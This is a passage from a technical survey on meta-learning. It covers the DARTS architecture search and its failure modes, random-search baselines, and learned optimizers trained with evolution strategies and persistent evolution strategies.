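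At the end of the search, DARTS keeps only the operation with the largest weight, which here is the convolution. The mixture solved the problem perfectly, but the convolution alone outputs 2, for a loss of 0.18. The skip connection has half the weight but would give a loss of only 0.08. Retraining would fix this particular choice, because the convolution could learn to output 1.4. If DARTS had wrongly chosen the skip connection, retraining the edge would not help, because a skip connection has no parameters to train.

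### Alternating updates

Liu and colleagues split the training data in half and, during the search, alternate between updating $\alpha$ to lower the validation loss $V$ on one half and updating the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the training loss $L$ on the other. This is the bilevel problem again, with the architecture in the outer loop. When they instead optimized $\alpha$ and $\theta$ together on all the data, the resulting cells did worse than their random-search baseline.

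The exact gradient for $\alpha$ would require training $\theta$ to its minimum after each change. Liu and colleagues approximate that minimum by a single training step,

$$\theta' = \theta - \xi\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\alpha),$$

and differentiate $V(\theta',\alpha)$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\alpha V(\theta',\alpha) \;-\; \xi\,\nabla^2_{\alpha,\theta} L(\theta,\alpha)\,\nabla_{\theta'} V(\theta',\alpha).$$

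The first term is the direct effect of the architecture on the validation loss. The second is its indirect effect through the weights, because a different $\alpha$ would have produced a different training step. DARTS therefore unrolls one step of training, like the online learning-rate rule.

The second term multiplies a matrix of mixed second derivatives by the vector $v = \nabla_{\theta'}V(\theta',\alpha)$. Two ordinary gradients are enough to estimate the product without forming the matrix:

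$$\nabla^2_{\alpha,\theta}L\; v \;\approx\; \frac{\nabla_\alpha L(\theta+\epsilon v,\alpha) - \nabla_\alpha L(\theta-\epsilon v,\alpha)}{2\epsilon}.$$

DARTS moves the weights a small distance forwards and backwards along $v$ and measures how the gradient with respect to $\alpha$ changes. The computation then grows with the number of weights plus the number of architecture parameters, whereas for the full matrix it would grow with their product.

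Setting $\xi = 0$ drops the second term and makes the search faster, but it can lead to the wrong $\alpha$, as a small example from Liu and colleagues shows. Let $L = (\theta-\alpha)^2$ and $V = \alpha\theta - 2\alpha + 1$. Training always brings $\theta$ to $\alpha$, so the true outer loss is $(\alpha-1)^2$, which is minimized at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 2$ and $\theta = -2$, the first term with $\xi = 0$ is $\theta - 2 = -4$, which pushes $\alpha$ up, away from 1. With $\xi = 0.5$, the training step gives $\theta' = 2$. The two terms are then 0 and 2, so $\alpha$ moves down, toward 1. The simplified rule settles at $\alpha = \theta = 2$, where the outer loss is 1 instead of 0.

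### Rounding and the published results

After 50 passes through the training half, DARTS turns the mixture into an ordinary network. For each computing node, it keeps the two incoming edges with the strongest operations, ignoring the zero operation. It keeps only the strongest operation on each edge and discards the trained weights. Liu and colleagues run the whole search four times and pick the cell that does best on validation data after a short training run. They then build a larger network from the chosen cells, using 20 instead of the eight used in the search, and train it from scratch for 600 passes.

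On CIFAR-10, the small colour photographs from the learning-rate experiments, the results were as follows:

| Method | Type of search | Test error (%) | Search cost (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B | evolution | 2.55 ± 0.05 | 3,150 |
| NASNet-A | reinforcement learning | 2.65 | 2,000 |
| DARTS, one-step approximation | gradient | 2.76 ± 0.09 | 4 |
| ENAS | reinforcement learning with weight sharing | 2.89 | 0.5 |
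| DARTS, $\xi = 0$ | gradient | 3.00 ± 0.14 | 1.5 |
| Random search, best of 24 | none | 3.29 ± 0.15 | 4 |

The GPU-days listed for DARTS exclude one GPU-day for choosing among the four cells and 1.5 for the final training. DARTS came close to the best earlier results with at most 1/500 of the compute. The result in the last row drew less attention at first, although the best of 24 randomly picked architectures came within about half a percentage point of DARTS.

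The image cell transferred fairly well to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with an error of 26.7%, compared with 26.0% for NASNet-A and 24.3% for the best AmoebaNet. A text cell that DARTS found on Penn Treebank reached a perplexity of 55.7 there, better than the 59.4 for random search. It did less well on the larger WikiText-2, where it reached 69.6, compared with 65.9 for a carefully tuned, hand-designed LSTM.

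### Collapse into skip connections

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in *DARTS+* that searching beyond a certain point produces a worse cell. The number of skip connections in the chosen cell keeps rising, and the accuracy of the retrained network falls. A cell made mostly of skip connections has few weights to train and behaves like a shallow network. Adjusting the learning rates, changing the data split or adding dropout to the skip connections only delayed this collapse.

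Liang and colleagues blame overfitting in the search network. On CIFAR-10, its weights reached 99% accuracy on the training half of the data but 88% on the validation half, and on CIFAR-100 validation accuracy was only 60%. They argue that the features computed in later cells then generalize worse than those from earlier cells, so the validation loss favours skip connections that carry the earlier features forward. Because every cell has the same design, skip connections then spread through the whole network. Their remedy, DARTS+, stops the search as soon as a cell contains two skip connections. It reached 2.32% error on CIFAR-10 in less than 0.4 GPU-days. But the limit of two came from an earlier method in which people had set it by hand, so people were again making part of the architecture decision.

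*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) showed that DARTS can fail even on easier problems than the original. The researchers built four reduced search spaces. S1 has two preselected operations on each edge. S2 offers a convolution or a skip connection, and S3 adds the zero operation. S4 offers a convolution or random noise. In the first three, DARTS filled most edges with skip connections. In S4, it selected noise for five of eight operations, although noise can only hurt the finished network.

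A fifth search space had only 81 architectures, so Zela and colleagues could train all of them in advance. DARTS found one close to the best, then moved away from it after about 40 passes, while the validation loss of the search network kept falling. The outer loop minimizes that loss, so monitoring it would not have revealed the failure.

Zela and colleagues looked instead at the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the validation loss with respect to $\alpha$, which measures curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Across 24 architectures in S1, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with the final test error. They therefore stop the search when the eigenvalue, averaged over several passes, has grown by more than a third in five passes, and they return the architecture from before that growth. In S4, this early stopping cut the average CIFAR-10 error from 6.95% to 4.17%.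 Stronger regularization of the network weights also kept the curvature low. Their recommended version, RobustDARTS, runs four searches with different amounts of regularization and keeps the best cell. In the original space, it lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.58% to 18.01% but made no real difference on CIFAR-10, where Liu and colleagues had developed DARTS.

### Competing explanations

Zela and colleagues use the rounding step to explain why high curvature would predict a bad network. The search ends at a minimum of the validation loss, and rounding moves $\alpha$ away from it. A move of length $d$ in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda d^2$, so rounding does more damage at a sharp minimum than at a flat one. In their measurements, accuracy never dropped much after rounding when curvature was low. However, the formula holds only for small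 moves, and replacing a mixture with a single operation is a large one. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020), which adds random noise during the search, also provides contrary evidence. The eigenvalue grew in those searches too, yet the networks matched or beat those from methods that keep it low. High curvature is therefore not a reliable sign of collapse, although it often accompanies it.

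In *DARTS-*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trace the problem to an unfair advantage of skip connections, which help to train deep networks whatever their merits in the final design. If a layer computes $f(x) + c\,x$, the gradient passing back through it is multiplied by $f'(x) + c$. When $f'$ is small, ten layers with $c = 0.5$ shrink the gradient to about a thousandth, while $c = 1$ preserves it. Chu and colleagues made $c$ trainable in ResNet-50, a standard image network with skip connections, and it settled near 1 whether it started at 0, 0.5 or 1. DARTS can get this benefit only by raising the architecture weights of the skip connections, which makes the rounding step more likely to keep them.

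Their remedy adds a separate skip connection to every edge, outside the competition:

$$\bar o(x) = c\,x + \sum_o p_o\,o(x).$$

The coefficient $c$ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 by the end of the search. Early on, the extra connection keeps the gradients flowing, so the architecture weights no longer need to serve that purpose. The average error in the original space fell from 2.91% to 2.63% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.58% to 17.51% on CIFAR-100. A search run directly on ImageNet reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for plain DARTS. These gains are good evidence that the training benefit of skip connections distorts the search. This distortion does not explain all of the collapse, because DARTS still chose noise in S4, which has no skip connection.

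Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, question whether the architecture weights measure how good an operation is. In a network trained on the search space S2, the skip connection had the larger weight on 12 of 14 edges. Wang and colleagues fixed each edge to one operation at a time, retrained the rest of the network and measured its accuracy. The convolution gave higher accuracy on half of the edges.

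They explain this with a property that the search network shares with ResNet: successive layers refine the same estimate. To test for it, they swapped edges within each cell of a trained search network. Accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 81.1%, whereas swapping layers in VGG, which has no skip connections, reduced it from 92.7% to 9.8%. If each edge is estimating the same ideal output $m$, then the skip connection contributes the estimate so far, $x$, and the convolution contributes a new one, $o(x)$. The best way to average two estimates with independent errors is to give more weight to the more accurate one:

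$$p_{\text{skip}} = \frac{\operatorname{var}(o(x)-m)}{\operatorname{var}(o(x)-m)+\operatorname{var}(x-m)}.$$

If the convolution's error has twice the variance of the skip connection's, the skip connection gets a weight of two thirds. But $x$ is accurate because of the convolutions before it, so a high weight doesn't justify replacing a convolution with a skip connection. Better training makes $x$ more accurate, which would explain why the problem gets worse during the search.

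Wang and colleagues therefore select operations by removal. They delete each operation on an edge in turn, measure how far the validation accuracy drops, and keep the operation whose removal does the most damage. They retrain the network for five passes before moving to the next edge. On the reduced spaces, the various remedies give these CIFAR-10 test errors, in per cent:

| Method | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
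|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 3.84 | 4.85 | 3.34 | 7.20 |
| Early stopping on the eigenvalue | 3.01 | 3.26 | 2.74 | 3.71 |
| RobustDARTS | 2.78 | 3.31 | 2.51 | 3.56 |
| Selection by removal | 3.50 | 2.79 | 2.49 | 2.64 |
| Selection by removal, equal architecture weights | 2.86 | 2.59 | 2.52 | 2.58 |

Selection by removal works on search networks that plain DARTS has already trained, including those that led to collapse, so these networks still contained good architectures that the rounding rule missed. In the original space, selection by removal reduced the error from 3.00% to 2.61%. Part of the gain comes from retraining between edges, which lowered the error to 2.85% even with the old selection rule. The 3.00% baseline matches the error of the simplified version of DARTS, but the one-step approximation had already reached 2.76%.

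In the last row of the table, Wang and colleagues held every architecture parameter at zero, so no gradient adjusted the architecture. The results were as good or better in three of the four spaces and almost equal in the other. On NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark with precomputed results for 15,625 architectures, DARTS had an error of 45.7%, which fell to 11.89% with selection by removal and to 6.20% when the architecture weights were also kept equal. Learning the architecture weights did help in the original DARTS space, where equal weights gave an error of 2.87%. In most of these tests, though, a shared set of network weights and a direct measurement of each operation were enough without learned architecture weights.

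### Random search

The best of 24 random architectures was a weak baseline for DARTS. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested random search more fairly. One version starts training many random architectures and repeatedly drops the worst, so it spends little compute on poor candidates. With about as much compute as DARTS, it reached 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, reducing DARTS's advantage from 0.53 percentage points to 0.09. On Penn Treebank, it tried over 300 architectures, where Liu and colleagues had tried eight, and reached a perplexity of 56.4.

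Their other version uses weight sharing. It trains one large network, activating a different random architecture for each batch, and then uses the shared weights to score 2,000 random architectures. This reached a perplexity of 55.5 on Penn Treebank, slightly better than the 55.7 that Liu and colleagues reported for DARTS, and performed about as well as DARTS on CIFAR-10. A repeat with other random seeds gave 56.5 on Penn Treebank, so the gap between the two methods there is smaller than the variation between runs. In the reduced spaces of Zela and colleagues, random search with shared weights beat plain DARTS in nine of 12 comparisons. The three exceptions were all in S4, the space with the noise operation.

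In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) skipped the search. They drew 214 random architectures from the DARTS space and trained each one fully on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the worst network still reached 96.18%. The published DARTS result corresponds to 97.24%, within one standard deviation of the average. The average random network also did better than the best of 24 in Liu and colleagues' baseline, another sign that the original comparison overstated the benefit of the search.

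The choices that people made beforehand mattered much more. Changes to the training procedure, such as data augmentation and longer training, shifted the accuracy of random architectures by over three points. The best of eight random architectures, trained with the full set of techniques, reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time. Replacing the candidate operations with a deliberately poor set lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points, so Yang and colleagues credit the hand-designed layout of the cells. The rankings of architectures within the search space were also unstable. When Yang and colleagues retrained 32 architectures with a different random seed, the old and new rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48, so they agreed on the order of only about 74% of pairs. Changing the number of cells, as DARTS does between search and final training, had a similar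 effect.

The original DARTS space is therefore a poor test of any search method. Its designers had already excluded almost every bad architecture, and those that remain differ too little in accuracy to show much about whether gradients can find good designs. Spaces with larger differences are more informative, and plain DARTS chose badly in S4 and NAS-Bench-201. Later versions fixed much of this, but if an expert must first exclude bad architectures from the search space, the expert is still doing much of the design work.

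### Architecture search for language models

Running every candidate operation at once also takes memory. Even for the small Penn Treebank model, Liu and colleagues searched with a hidden layer of 300 units and then trained the chosen cell with 850. The gap between the search model and the final model would be much greater for a large language model, where few developers would have enough memory to hold several versions of every layer.

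Researchers still apply differentiable search to language models in 2026, but to narrower decisions. *DASH* (2026) presents a differentiable search for hybrid attention that takes minutes on a single GPU. Attention lets a language model relate each word to others in the text, and hybrid designs combine full attention with substitutes that need less computation. This decision suits relaxation well because 32 mixing weights can represent all of the more than four billion combinations possible in a 32-layer model with two kinds of attention. *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) addresses the same choice at the level of individual tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

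Other recent searches address efficiency. *Elastic Architecture Search for Efficient Language Models* (Wang, 2025) looks for compact language models by varying the dimensions of their transformer blocks and the number of attention heads. *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts* (2026) applies architecture search to models that send each token through only a few of many subnetworks.

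People still design the basic architecture of these models. Researchers designed the transformer by hand, and developers generally test changes to it with trial runs on smaller models, much as they do for learning rates. Nothing public suggests that a DARTS-style search chose the overall architecture of a leading language model. Some researchers now have a language-model agent carry out the trial runs, as in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026). An agent that writes code can propose new operations, whereas DARTS can only reweight those on a preset list.

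## The LSTM optimizer of 2016 and the instability of meta-training

Hypergradients and DARTS leave the update rule, such as SGD or Adam, unchanged. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) replaced the rule with a small neural network, trained by backpropagating through the training runs it controlled. The network beat the standard optimizers on problems like those in its meta-training. Later researchers kept the idea of a learned optimizer but mostly stopped training it this way, because meta-gradients through long training runs are often useless.

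### One small network, applied to every weight

A learned optimizer computes the update from the gradient and a memory of earlier steps:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u_t, \qquad (u_t,\, r_{t+1}) = m_z\bigl(\nabla L(\theta_t),\, r_t\bigr).$$

Here $m_z$ is the optimizer network, $u_t$ is the update it proposes and $r_t$ is its memory. The meta-parameters $z$ are the weights of this network.

Andrychowicz and colleagues apply the same small network to each weight of the model separately. The network takes in a weight's gradient and outputs the change to that weight. A network that took in all the gradients together would be far too large. For a model with 16,000 weights, one layer connecting every gradient to every update would already need 256 million meta-parameters. The shared network is an LSTM with two layers of 20 units, and it has roughly 5,000 meta-parameters whatever the size of the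 model. Each weight has its own copy of the LSTM's memory, so weights with different gradient histories receive different updates, and the LSTM can learn something like momentum. The memory takes up 80 numbers per weight, compared with two for Adam.

Gradients can differ in size by many orders of magnitude, which neural networks handle badly. The optimizer therefore receives two numbers for each gradient $g$:

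$$g \;\to\; \begin{cases} \bigl(\tfrac{1}{p}\log|g|,\ \operatorname{sgn}(g)\bigr) & \text{if } |g| \ge e^{-p},\\[2pt] \bigl(-1,\ e^{p} g\bigr) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $p = 10$. A gradient of 0.01 becomes $(-0.46, 1)$ and one of 0.0001 becomes $(-0.92, 1)$. A gradient of 0.00001 is below the threshold and becomes $(-1, 0.22)$.

### The summed loss and the shortened gradient

The outer loss adds up the training loss over all steps of a run, averaged over many training problems:

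$$V(z) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\theta_t)\Bigr].$$

Andrychowicz and colleagues sum the losses from every step, although the final loss alone would be closer to what a user wants. They truncate the backward pass, so if only the final loss counted, a stretch of training that did not include the last step would supply no gradient. Summing the losses gives every stretch a gradient, but it also rewards fast early progress. In most of their experiments, each run lasted 100 steps and the backward pass covered 20 steps at a time.

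Andrychowicz and colleagues also drop the second derivatives. The gradients that enter the LSTM depend on $z$ through the weights $\theta_t$, and differentiating through that dependence requires the Hessian of the model's loss. They treat the gradients as fixed inputs instead. In the one-weight example with $\eta = 0.1$ and ten steps, the same shortcut changes the derivative with respect to the learning rate from $-1.35$ to $-2.27$. The sign is still right, but the magnitude is too large because the shortcut ignores that a higher rate would have made the later gradients smaller.

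### Where it won and where it failed

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared the LSTM with SGD, Adam, Nesterov momentum, and RMSprop, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradient. They tuned the learning rate of each of these four optimizers for every problem and left the other settings at their defaults. The LSTM clearly outperformed them on random quadratic functions of ten variables. It also did better on an MNIST classifier with a single hidden layer of 20 units, including when run for 200 steps. The same was true after they doubled the width of the hidden layer or added a second layer.

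A single LSTM was not enough on CIFAR-10, so the experiment used one for the convolutional layers and another for the fully connected layer. This pair learned faster than the hand-designed optimizers, even when the test used different image classes from those in meta-training. In a fourth experiment, the optimizer adjusted the pixels of a photograph to imitate a painting's style. Meta-training used a single style and images with 12,288 pixel values, but the optimizer still did very well on a new style and images with 49,152 values.

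All of these runs were short. On MNIST, 100 steps of 128 examples each cover about a fifth of the training images, whereas networks normally train for many passes through the data.

The optimizer was meta-trained on an MNIST network with the sigmoid activation function, which squashes each unit's input smoothly into the range from 0 to 1. It could not train the network properly when the network used ReLU instead, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The CIFAR-10 network also used ReLU, so an LSTM can handle the function if meta-training includes it.

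It also failed on longer runs. In *Learning Gradient Descent*, Lv, Jiang and Li (2017) reported that the loss rose sharply if the optimizer ran for much more than 200 steps. In *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) found that earlier learned optimizers stopped making progress in long runs, even on problems they had been meta-trained on.

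Lv and colleagues thought that the optimizer had memorized step sizes instead of learning to find them. For the loss $\lambda\theta^2$, multiplying the gradient by $1/(2\lambda)$ reaches the minimum in one step. An optimizer meta-trained on only one value of $\lambda$ can memorize this multiplier, and it will then fail at another value. Lv and colleagues therefore rescaled the model's weights at random during meta-training, by factors between about 1/20 and 20. They also divided the gradients by their recent size before passing them to the LSTM, as Adam does. Their optimizer, RNNprop, was meta-trained only on 100-step runs but kept lowering the MNIST loss for 10,000 steps, though it ended slightly behind some hand-designed optimizers. Wichrowska and colleagues also built in features of hand-designed optimizers, and varied the length of the meta-training runs. After meta-training on small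 toy problems, their optimizer could train large ImageNet models for thousands of steps.

Part of the improvement thus came from putting human knowledge about optimizers back in. Researchers could also meta-train on runs as long as those they care about, but then the meta-gradient becomes unstable.

### A product with one factor per step

The backward recurrence multiplies by one matrix for each step of training. This matrix, the Jacobian of the step, contains the derivatives of the new training state with respect to the old one. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, write out the result for plain gradient descent, where the learning rate is the only meta-parameter:

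$$\frac{dL(\theta_T)}{d\eta} = -\,g_T \cdot \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \Bigl(\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta H_j)\Bigr)\, g_i .$$

Here $g_i$ and $H_i$ are the gradient and Hessian at step $i$. For $T = 1$ the product is empty and the formula reduces to the hypergradient in the online rule. For a long run, the first term has $T-1$ matrices. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each matrix multiplies a small difference by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The difference shrinks if $\lambda$ is between 0 and $2/\eta$, and grows if $\lambda$ is negative or greater than $2/\eta$. Most neural networks have negative curvature in some directions.

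In the one-weight example, a learning rate of 2.1 multiplies the weight by $-1.1$ at each step, and the derivative after $T$ steps is $T \times 1.1^{2T-1}$. This is 1.1 after one step, about 61 after ten and about $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ after 100. At a learning rate of 1.9, the factor is $-0.9$ and the derivative after 100 steps is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. Changing the learning rate by about 10% therefore changes the derivative by 17 orders of magnitude, so no single outer step size suits both learning rates. The outer step size of 0.5, which worked well from $\eta = 0.1$ with ten steps, would move $\eta$ from 2.1 to about minus nine billion with 100 steps.

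This example is fairly harmless because the loss explodes together with its derivative, and the derivative's sign correctly indicates that $\eta$ should fall. Capping the size of the meta-gradient would solve the problem here, but it helps less when the weights stay bounded and only the derivative explodes.

Not every training run behaves like this. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) points out that, for a convex loss and a stable step size, the Jacobian of the whole run never amplifies a small change to the weights. The researchers also computed this Jacobian for a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,810 weights. In about 3,000 directions, training neither noticeably stretched nor shrank a small change. But a meta-gradient can be ruined if small changes grow at every step in even one direction.

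### Chaotic training

Metz and colleagues illustrate the instability with the loss $(w-4)(w-3)w^2$, which has a shallow minimum at 0 and a deeper one near 3.5. Gradient descent starts at $w=-1.2$, and the meta-parameter is the momentum. With little momentum, $w$ settles at 0. With more, it crosses the hump to the deeper minimum, and with more still, it swings between the two before settling in one. As the run gets longer, the plot of final loss against momentum looks more like a series of cliffs. Its slope is nearly zero on the flat parts and enormous at the edges, and neither helps to find the best momentum.

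They saw the same in a small neural network trained with Adam. They varied the learning rate by about 1%, between 0.1469 and 0.1484, and kept the data and all other sources of randomness fixed. The runs had drifted far apart within 40 steps. These rates are very high for Adam, which fits what Maclaurin and colleagues had noticed about high learning rates three years earlier.

Mathematicians call a system chaotic if its state stays within bounds while nearby trajectories separate exponentially fast. The usual measure is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate per step of a tiny difference:

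$$\lambda_{\max} = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\log \bigl\| J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_1 \bigr\|,$$

where $J_t$ is the Jacobian of step $t$. Chaos requires a positive exponent. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that the loss gradients of a recurrent network inevitably diverge if its states settle into chaotic motion. Training is itself a recurrence, with the weights as its state, so the same danger applies, although a finite run may end before the growth does much damage.

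Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, propose checking the eigenvalues of the Jacobian as a practical test. If all are below one in magnitude, the product of Jacobians stays bounded. If many exceed one, gradients may explode. They tried the test on Ant, a simulated walking robot controlled by a neural network. With an ordinary random initialization, many eigenvalues were above one and the gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulation steps. When they shrank the controller's initial weights to a hundredth, most eigenvalues were close to one and the gradient stayed moderate. The test is only rough when the Jacobian changes from step to step, because growth then depends on the whole product, but their measurements of the product agreed with the test.

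For learned optimizers, the 2021 paper measured the variance of the meta-gradient instead. It grew modestly with the horizon for some meta-parameters and exponentially for others. Metz and colleagues chose the most illustrative of ten candidate settings for this demonstration, and they say that many random directions gave a flat, well-behaved outer loss. Chaos therefore affects only some regions, but they add that optimization generally moves towards those regions.

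Truncation keeps the product short but introduces bias. In the 2018 paper, Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate for a small MNIST network over runs of 10,000 steps, starting from 0.001, which was already close to the best value. With short windows, the outer loop lowered the rate and made the outer loss worse, while windows of 1,000 steps or more led it to raise the rate and improve the loss. This is the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues had described, except that the windows here covered the entire run. Each window's gradient still omitted the effects of its updates on later windows, and the sum of the truncated gradients tended to point away from the true gradient.

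In the robot experiments, capping did not help at any strength the researchers tried, and truncation worked for only a narrow range of window lengths. To get a usable gradient over long runs, researchers have to change either the training process or the way they estimate the gradient. Engstrom and colleagues later changed the training process, looking for set-ups in which the final model changes smoothly with the meta-parameters. Researchers working on learned optimizers mostly changed how they estimate the gradient.

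### Smoothing the outer loss

A cliff becomes a slope if one averages over its surroundings. Instead of $V(z)$, the outer loop can minimize the average outer loss over random perturbations of the meta-parameters:

$$\bar V(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\bigl[V(z+\epsilon)\bigr], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The perturbations follow a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets how widely the average reaches. There are two ways to estimate its gradient from $N$ random perturbations. One can backpropagate through each perturbed run and average the results. Or one can use evolution strategies (ES), which need only the values of the outer loss:

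$$\hat g_{\text{backprop}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla V(z+\epsilon_i), \qquad \hat g_{\text{ES}} = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon_i\, V(z+\epsilon_i).$$

The second formula gives each perturbation a weight equal to the loss it produced, so the estimate points towards perturbations with high losses and a descent step moves away from them. In practice researchers use every perturbation twice, once with each sign, which removes much of the noise:

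$$\hat g_{\text{ES}} = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N/2} \epsilon_i\,\bigl(V(z+\epsilon_i) - V(z-\epsilon_i)\bigr).$$

Both estimators are correct on average, but their variances can differ greatly. Suppose that the outer loss is 1 for negative $z$ and drops to 0 just above zero, along a ramp of width 0.001. Let $z = -0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. The smoothed loss is then 0.84 and has a slope of $-2.4$. Backpropagation returns 0 for almost every perturbation and $-1{,}000$ for the one in about 400 that lands on the ramp, so its variance is about 2,400. A single ES pair has a variance of about 14. Making the ramp ten times steeper raises the first variance to 24,000 but hardly changes the second, because ES depends on the height of the drop.

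Metz and colleagues found an even larger difference when they meta-trained an actual learned optimizer. At first the variance of the backpropagated gradient was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of the ES estimate, and by the end it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher. Their 2018 method computes both estimates and weights each by the inverse of its variance. For example, if the variances are 1 and 100, the less noisy estimate gets 99% of the weight.

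With this combined gradient they meta-trained an optimizer of about 1,000 weights, a plain network without recurrence, and gradually lengthened the unroll from 50 to 10,000 steps. They tested it by training small convolutional networks on images from ImageNet classes that meta-training had not included. It lowered the training loss faster than tuned versions of Adam, RMSprop and momentum, even in wall-clock time. On most of 100 test problems it also beat a version of Adam whose eight settings had been tuned by trying over 2,000 combinations. The combined estimator did better than either estimator alone. Fixed unrolls of 10 or 100 steps produced poor optimizers, and fixed unrolls of 1,000 steps produced very uneven results. The success was narrow, however, because nearly all the comparisons used the one architecture from meta-training.

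### Persistent Evolution Strategies

ES tolerates chaos, but each gradient estimate requires many complete training runs. Applying ES to short segments of a run reduces the computation but brings back the truncation bias. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) introduced a method that uses short segments without this bias.

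Truncated ES starts every segment from a common state and draws new perturbations. It can therefore only detect how a perturbation affects the loss within the same segment. Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES) runs $N$ copies of the training run side by side and lets each keep its own weights from one segment to the next. Each copy receives a new perturbation in every segment and also keeps a running total of all its perturbations so far. When a segment ends, PES multiplies the loss by this total, whereas truncated ES uses only the latest perturbation:

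$$\hat g_{\text{PES}} = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} \xi_k^{(i)}\, V_k^{(i)}, \qquad \xi_k^{(i)} = \epsilon_1^{(i)} + \dots + \epsilon_k^{(i)}.$$

$V_k^{(i)}$ is the summed loss of copy $i$ in segment $k$. The outer loop can update $z$ after each segment, using that segment's part of the sum.

Suppose a run has two segments and a meta-parameter $z$ that does harm at first and good later, like the high learning rates on the noisy quadratic. Raising $z$ in either segment raises that segment's loss at a rate of 1, but raising it in the first segment also lowers the second segment's loss at a rate of 5. The true derivative of the total loss is $1 + 1 - 5 = -3$. Truncated ES misses the first segment's effect on the second and gives $+2$ on average, which has the wrong sign. In PES, the perturbation total for the second segment still includes the perturbation from the first, so the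 two segments' expected contributions are $1$ and $1 - 5 = -4$, which add up to $-3$.

In the comparison of methods below, $F$ and $B$ are the compute for one forward and one backward step, $S$ is the size of the training state, and $P$ is the number of meta-parameters. A full run has $T$ steps and a segment has $K$.

| Method | Compute per estimate | Memory | Truncation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, full run | $T(F+B)$ | $TS$ | no |
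| Backpropagation, truncated | $K(F+B)$ | $KS$ | yes |
| ES, full run | $NTF$ | $NS$ | no |
| ES, truncated | $NKF$ | $NS$ | yes |
| PES | $NKF$ | $N(S+P)$ | no |

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, each segment has four, ES and PES use 100 copies, and a backward step takes twice as much compute as a forward one. One meta-parameter update then takes as much compute as 3,000 forward steps with full backpropagation, 100,000 with full ES, and 400 with PES. PES still has to go through all 250 segments to cover the run, but it can update the meta-parameters after each one. Neither ES nor PES has to store a run's history, and the copies can run on separate machines.

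The number of meta-parameters, $P$, is a harder limit. If the outer loss is linear with gradient $g$, the gradient estimate from a single ES pair has a total variance of $(P+1)\,|g|^2$, so reducing the typical error to the size of the gradient takes about $P$ pairs. That is feasible for an optimizer with 1,000 weights, especially since the outer loop averages over many updates, but impractical for a million separate data weights. Backpropagation has its main advantage on problems of that kind.

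PES adds some noise because the running totals grow with every segment. When Vicol and colleagues split a text of 10,000 characters into more and more segments for a tiny LSTM, the variance first fell and then rose in proportion to the number of segments. Adding the backpropagated gradient of the latest segment lowered the variance by a factor of 10 to 100. Like other methods that update $z$ during a run, PES also introduces an error because the current weights depend partly on older values of $z$. Small outer steps limit this error.

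PES performed in tests as the theory predicts. Vicol and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer for a small CIFAR-10 network, using runs of 1,000 steps split into segments of four. PES reached lower losses than truncated ES and depended less on the optimizer's starting weights. It also found good values for the MNIST learning-rate schedule of Wu and colleagues, while truncated ES settled on poor ones. Because PES needs no derivatives, it could tune the schedule directly for validation accuracy, and in another experiment it tuned the number of units in each layer along with learning rates and momentum.

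### Meta-training without backpropagation

Most later researchers meta-train learned optimizers without backpropagating through training. The inner loop still uses ordinary gradients of the model's loss, but the outer loop estimates its gradient from the losses of runs with perturbed optimizer parameters. Rezk and colleagues report that VeLO, the largest such project, used evolution strategies (ES) with paired perturbations. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) describe the same shift across the field in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* and use persistent evolution strategies (PES) with 50-step segments.

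Long runs remain difficult even with an unbiased estimate. Huang and colleagues point out that meta-training usually starts every run from random weights, and that common ways of choosing the run length favour short runs. The optimizer therefore gets most of its training on early steps, which it soon handles well, and too little on the later ones, where it fails. A run that diverges late produces very large meta-gradients, which disturb the outer optimizer for some time. To address this, they save the training state at the lowest loss a run has reached and start some later runs from there. Doing this often made meta-training unstable again, so they first have the learned optimizer imitate a hand-designed one and only gradually let it take over.

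## VeLO and Celo2: learned optimizers on models larger than they were trained on

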